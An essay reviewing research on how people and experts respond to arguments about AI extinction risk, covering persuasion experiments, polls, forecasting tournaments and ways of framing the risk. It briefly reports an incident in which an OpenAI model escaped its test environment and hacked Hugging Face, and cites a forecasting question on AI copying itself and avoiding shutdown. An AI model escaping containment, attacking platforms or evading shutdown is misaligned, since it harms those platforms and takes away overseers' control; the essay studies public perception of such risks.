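In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young report four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and 65 percent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

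The argument that many experts are worried was the least successful. One reader suggested that this was because it mentioned an expert estimate of about 5 percent, while the participants' own median estimate was 11 percent and their average 24 percent. Someone who guessed 24 percent may find 5 percent reassuring. The aeroplane analogy avoids this problem because readers compare 10 percent with the tiny risk of an ordinary flight, but that contrast is not evidence about AI.

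Grace and Young included a control argument that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Some may have meant that the claim about music was convincing. A high rating for a message about AI does not show that it changed anyone's mind about the danger.

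An early version of the poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. As in the asbestos trial, people who heard the other side reacted very differently from those who hadn't, so a message that works on its own may fail in a debate.

Examples of familiar risks can also change people's estimates, and may have done so in an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. College graduates' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million when they saw examples of other risks and answered in odds. Because the researchers added the examples and changed the format together, nobody knows which caused the drop. One reader proposed testing them separately, for example by showing one group tiny risks as percentages and another group common risks as odds. Until someone runs such a test, neither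 estimate is a very reliable measure of what the public believes.

Longer exposure to talk of extinction does raise concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public. Participants were still much more worried about the present harms, and Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that the public needs to understand both.

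*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether humanlike descriptions of AI change people's views. The researchers expected frightening articles to shift opinions, so they gave one group a packet of "Doomsday" articles as a check that the experiment could detect a change after a single reading session.

A message can raise concern without being the best way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and the least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

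The method forces people to rank the messages, so one theme must come last even if all six persuade. Participants also did not have to sign a petition or call a politician, so the results show which messages they preferred, and Grace and Young found preference to be a poor guide to belief. Still, the result matters to campaigners, who have limited time and money and must choose a message.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, is a possible counterexample, since it was full of death and changed public opinion. They answer that its viewers already knew what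 had happened to Hiroshima.

A real event may change how people respond to warnings about AI, as Hiroshima changed how people responded to the film. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious showed messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

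Before the August sessions, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

This was not a controlled experiment. The firm did not randomly assign people to the two rounds, and different people probably attended each. The August script also admitted that the dangers sounded like Hollywood and dropped a weak argument about AI making people stupid. The story probably did help, since the change was large and participants talked about it, but it is about hacking and cannot show how likely extinction is. Participants in July supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those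 rules may not need to settle the question of extinction.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several narratives was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although the others came from real news reports. It advises using analogies that people can easily imagine. That inference is plausible, but the result concerns stories with a victim, not analogies, and "compelling" may again mean something different from "believable". Vividness would also help a misleading analogy as much as a sound one.

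The largest shift in estimates came from an event where people listened for much longer. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 percent lowered theirs.

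No comparison group attended a different talk, and the newcomers may have learned what answer the room expected, so it is hard to say how much of the change was understanding. The organisers also measured the change immediately, and the other studies of AI messages have the same limitation, since people answered during or soon after exposure. The seat-belt studies are a reason for caution, because people said the lifetime message had changed their habits but the attendant's records showed no clear effect.

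### Polls on the danger

In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In all five surveys the article compared, negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly.

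Quinnipiac asked about concern, so its result does not show how probable people think extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can reasonably be very concerned, and may be more concerned than someone who puts it at 10 percent but has other worries. The question also gave no date and asked about a threat to survival, which need not end in extinction.

People can also be concerned about AI without treating it as a priority. When Trippenbach's colleagues at the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five Western countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Quinnipiac ran its survey more than a year later and asked different questions, so comparing the two cannot show whether AI has moved up the list.

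### What moves experts

Experts have had far more time to persuade each other than the Harvard audience had, but they have changed their views much less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group and the sceptics debated the risk for eight weeks. Half the sceptics spent at least 80 hours on it, and half the worried group spent at least 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI was getting from politicians and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments.

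The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely this century, with medians of 90 and 88 percent. They disagreed about how quickly it would come to dominate events, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while many in the worried group started from the fact that humans often wiped out large animals when they reached new continents.

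The researchers asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates most. The best crux the participants shared was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

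The institute gives two examples to show how informative the better questions were for many participants. A worried forecaster who starts at 25 percent would move to about 6 percent if a certain event happened and to about 30 percent if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1 percent would move to 3.4 percent after one answer to a different question and to 0.4 percent after the other. The worried forecaster's lowest estimate, about 6 percent, would still be above the sceptic's highest, 3.4 percent.

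The worried participants wanted to know about progress in keeping AI under human control, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI could help create lethal technologies or would seek power. The sceptics put little weight on arguments with many logical steps, but expected to change their minds if somebody demonstrated the dangerous abilities. Conservatives in the Engagious groups reacted similarly when they heard about a real incident instead of a warning.

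The much-discussed effects of AI on the economy over the next few years were a weak crux, as were many measures of AI progress. The institute's 2026 survey asked people to assume a whole path of progress, and the experts' median risk of catastrophe was five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. People can infer only a little from a single test score by 2030 about which path we are on, so the score can be a weak crux even if they think the pace of progress greatly affects the risk. The experts answered in May and June, before the Hugging Face incident, so we cannot tell from the survey whether it changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's first repeat of an earlier question, on AI's effect on society by 2040. More repeats would make it easier to see how events change forecasts.

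In the earlier tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. These believers also made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The sceptics' long-range forecasts could not be tested quickly either, so this does not show which side is right.

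The disagreement is partly about timing. The 2023 project counted extinction as an existential catastrophe, as well as a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for a million years. A second question covered the next thousand years and also counted the loss of half the population or very low well-being. Its median estimates were 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

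Some sceptics also found their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of disaster. People who disagree widely about the size of the risk may therefore agree that it is unacceptable, and arguing further about the number may not be worth their time.

### Common framings

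The table sets out what common ways of describing the risk convey and hide, and whether the judgement rests on experiment or on argument.

| Framing | What it conveys | What it hides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aeroplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing | Nobody would take this risk for a small benefit | How large AI's benefits might be, the date, and the engineers who disagree | Argument. Nobody seems to have tested it against alternatives |
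| "We accept driving and flying" | A life without any risk is impossible | Lack of consent, and the impossibility of learning from extinction | Argument, with some support from the asbestos trial |
| Russian roulette | Somebody is imposing the danger | Any benefit, and uncertainty about the number of bullets | Argument |
| Risky surgery | Refusing also costs lives | Lack of consent, and patients with different interests | Argument |
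| "Half the experts say 10 percent" | Informed people take the danger seriously | The other half, and how few people answered | Experiment: a similar appeal to experts did not raise people's estimates |
| A bare percentage | A size that people can compare with other numbers | The event, the period, and how little anyone knows | Mostly argument. Experiments show that the answer format changes estimates |
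| Odds beside everyday risks | Some risks are extremely small | The effect the examples may have on the answer | Experiment, but it changed the format and the examples together |
| A real incident | AI systems can behave in ways nobody intended | The distance between a hack and extinction | Focus groups without random assignment |
| Extinction headlines | Some people expect a catastrophe | How likely they think it is | Experiment for the rise in concern, argument for what they hide |

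### Rewriting "a 10 percent chance of a crash"

A better statement would give the event, the period, the conditions, the people who made the estimate, the spread of their answers and the baseline risk. We can start by restating the figure behind the aeroplane essay:

In 2022, 162 machine learning researchers estimated the chance that people will fail to control advanced AI, causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of them said 10 percent or more.

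This version includes the event, the estimators, and a hint of the spread. It lacks a baseline, and it lacks a time period because the survey question set no deadline. Anyone who keeps the 10 percent figure has to leave both blank or make them up.

The 2022 forecasting tournament had clearer questions, so a fuller statement has to use its numbers instead:

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among people with strong records of predicting other events was 0.38 percent. Both estimates allow for whatever governments and companies may do to prevent it. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 6 percent among experts and 1 percent among the other forecasters. All these figures are judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

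The figures for all causes are only a substitute for the baseline risk. Subtracting 3 from 6 would not give the baseline, because the difference between two medians may not match any expert's estimate, and because AI could also make pandemics or wars more or less dangerous. The figures still show that the experts thought the world faced other serious dangers.

The spread also has two sources, since people may disagree about the evidence or have hardly any. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might put the chance of rolling a star at a third. But you are certain of only one star in six sides, and up to four sides could have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 your "belief" in a star, the 4/6 its "plausibility", and the gap between them your ignorance.

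For AI, he suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who answers 25, 75 and 0 percent has firm views. Another who answers 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 percent knows almost nothing, but the little evidence this expert has is split in the same ratio. Both could report a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and a government given only that figure couldn't tell them apart.

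Lohn's questions would improve the statement, but they do not replace the probability. A passenger who learns that almost nobody knows whether the aeroplane is safe still has to decide whether to board, and needs some way to weigh what is unknown. Nobody asked the tournament's forecasters to separate their ignorance from their evidence, so the last sentence of the statement goes as far on this as their forecasts allow.

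Even a 0.38 percent risk is more than seven times the 1 in 2,000 that a week's holiday would justify, so a passenger should still stay at home after the number is corrected, whichever forecasters she believes. The rewritten statement does not specify how much the trip is worth.

The rewritten statement is also long and rather dull, and people may forget it sooner than the aeroplane question. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people the aeroplane question, the bare 10 percent or the rewritten statement, and having half of each group also read a reply from the other side. They could then ask what event the number covers and by when, how large the risk seems, and whether companies should be allowed to take it, and repeat the questions a month later.
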